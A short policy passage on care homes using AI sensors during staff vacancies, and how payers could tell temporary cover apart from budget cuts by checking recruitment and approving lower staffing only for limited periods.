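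The two sides are partly describing different homes. Some are trying to fill a vacancy and use the sensor in the meantime. Others cut the post from the budget once they have the sensor. Contributors to Lacey's briefing worried that pressure to save money could rush councils into using AI before considering the consequences, which makes the second case more likely. A payer can distinguish the two by checking whether the home still budgets for the post, advertises it at the local wage and hires suitable applicants. The payer could then approve lower staffing for six months at a time, and require the home to show before each renewal that it is still recruiting and that residents have not lost contact.
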